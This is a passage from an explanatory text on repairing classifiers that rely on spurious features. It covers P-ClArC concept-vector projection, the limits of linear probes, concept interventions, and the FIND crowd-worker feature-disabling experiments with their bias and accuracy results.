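P-ClArC assumes that everything the network should keep lies at right angles to v. In the two-channel example, suppose the linear classifier returns v = (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0), perhaps because the tagged pictures also showed larger horses. The repair then changes the activations of an untagged picture from (0, 10) to (−2.4, 8.2), which weakens the evidence for the horse.

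*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) measured such collateral damage. With an ordinary concept vector, P-ClArC significantly reduced the network's accuracy on clean pictures. A vector made orthogonal to those of other concepts caused less damage but did slightly worse on pictures with the artefact, so a developer who tested only those pictures would have chosen the more harmful repair.

A concept vector can also point to the wrong thing. According to *Probing the Probes* (2025), linear classifiers often separate pictures with and without a concept very accurately while relying heavily on features that accompany it. High accuracy at recognising tagged pictures is therefore weak evidence that v represents the tag. Delzer and Bender add that noise in the activations can pull the classifier's weights away from the concept's true direction. They describe an alternative, the pattern concept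 activation vector, meant to avoid this.

An accurate correction can make a prediction worse. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (2026) studies corrections to single predictions in models that first estimate a list of concepts and then combine them. If the model estimates concept j as q_j and its true value is c_j, correcting it changes the class score by (c_j − q_j)w_j, where w_j is the concept's weight. Suppose the model gives 0.4 to a concept that is present and has a weight of −2 for the right class. Correcting the 0.4 to 1 lowers that class's score by 1.2. This may happen because the weight is wrong, or because an error in another concept had been cancelling this one out.

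### Repairs chosen by crowd workers

In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, the researchers chose the artefacts themselves. In *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020), online workers decided what to remove from text classifiers. Each classifier had 30 internal features that responded to short phrases. For each feature, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation to find the phrases in the training texts that activated it, and drew those phrases as a word cloud. A word cloud summarises many texts, as a strategy cluster does, but it describes one part of the network rather than a group of predictions.

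Ten workers looked at each word cloud and said which class it suited, if any. If the majority disagreed with the way the network used the feature, the researchers disabled it. The network computes its class probabilities as

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

where f holds the 30 feature values, W their weights for each class and b a constant for each class. Q starts as a table of ones, and ⊙ multiplies it with W entry by entry. Setting a feature's column in Q to zero cuts its connection to every class. The researchers then retrained the remaining weights of this last step on the original data.

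They first checked whether workers could judge features from word clouds. They split a restaurant review classifier's 30 features into three groups of ten by the workers' average ratings. Disabling the best-rated ten hurt the classifier much more than disabling the middle ten, and disabling the worst-rated ten slightly improved it. However, disabling the worst-rated ten slightly hurt a product classifier, so features that look useless to people can still carry some information.

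In the second experiment, the classifier had to tell surgeons from nurses by their biographies and had learned to use gender. The researchers told the workers not to treat gender-related words as a sign of either profession. The workers' votes disabled about 11 features. One measure of bias, the sum of the gaps between each gender's false positive rate and the overall rate, fell from 0.250 to 0.163. The same measure for false negatives fell from 0.338 to 0.149.

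The workers had kept features for phrases such as "his surgical expertise", which refer to both gender and profession. When one annotator disabled every feature that prominently involved gendered words, the bias fell further and the F1 score fell from 0.950 to 0.933.

The same procedure increased gender bias in a classifier for abusive language. The workers voted to disable 12 of the 30 features, but many of the remaining features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women. A stricter annotator disabled 18 features, which reduced most of the bias measures but lowered the F1 score on the original dataset by 4%.

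In the third experiment, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, partly by the names of frequent posters. Workers' votes disabled about 14 features. The F1 score then rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about religion, where the names were useless. It fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts, so testing only on those would have made the repair look harmful.

These results are encouraging, because people without access to the code improved several models. But the researchers did not compare word clouds with another way of choosing features, so the study doesn't show how much the word clouds contributed. The results were less promising with a recurrent network, whose features were harder to summarise in word clouds. The work also grows with the number of features, and BERT-base, a widely used language model, has 768 in its final layer.

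### What measurement can verify

Researchers can test whether a repair has changed a model's behaviour as intended without recruiting participants. Software can measure the model's accuracy on clean data, on data with the artefact and on data from another source, as well as its error rates for different groups of people. Such measurements revealed the increased bias of the abusive language classifier, although ten workers had judged every feature. The test pictures should contain the artefact itself, because a test that instead adds the concept vector that the repair removes proves little.

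An ordinary test set is not enough to judge a repair. If it contains the artefact, a successful repair can lower the score, but so can damage to the classifier. Distinguishing these cases requires tests on both clean and deliberately altered data.

People have to judge which features a model ought to use, because this cannot be measured. The researchers judged that a mannequin's head is not a proper sign of a stole, and they also used their judgement when reading heatmaps to decide whether a concept vector stood for the intended artefact. Measurements can show the trade-off between accuracy and bias in the two repairs of the surgeon and nurse classifier, but the choice between them depends on how much accuracy somebody is willing to give up for less bias.
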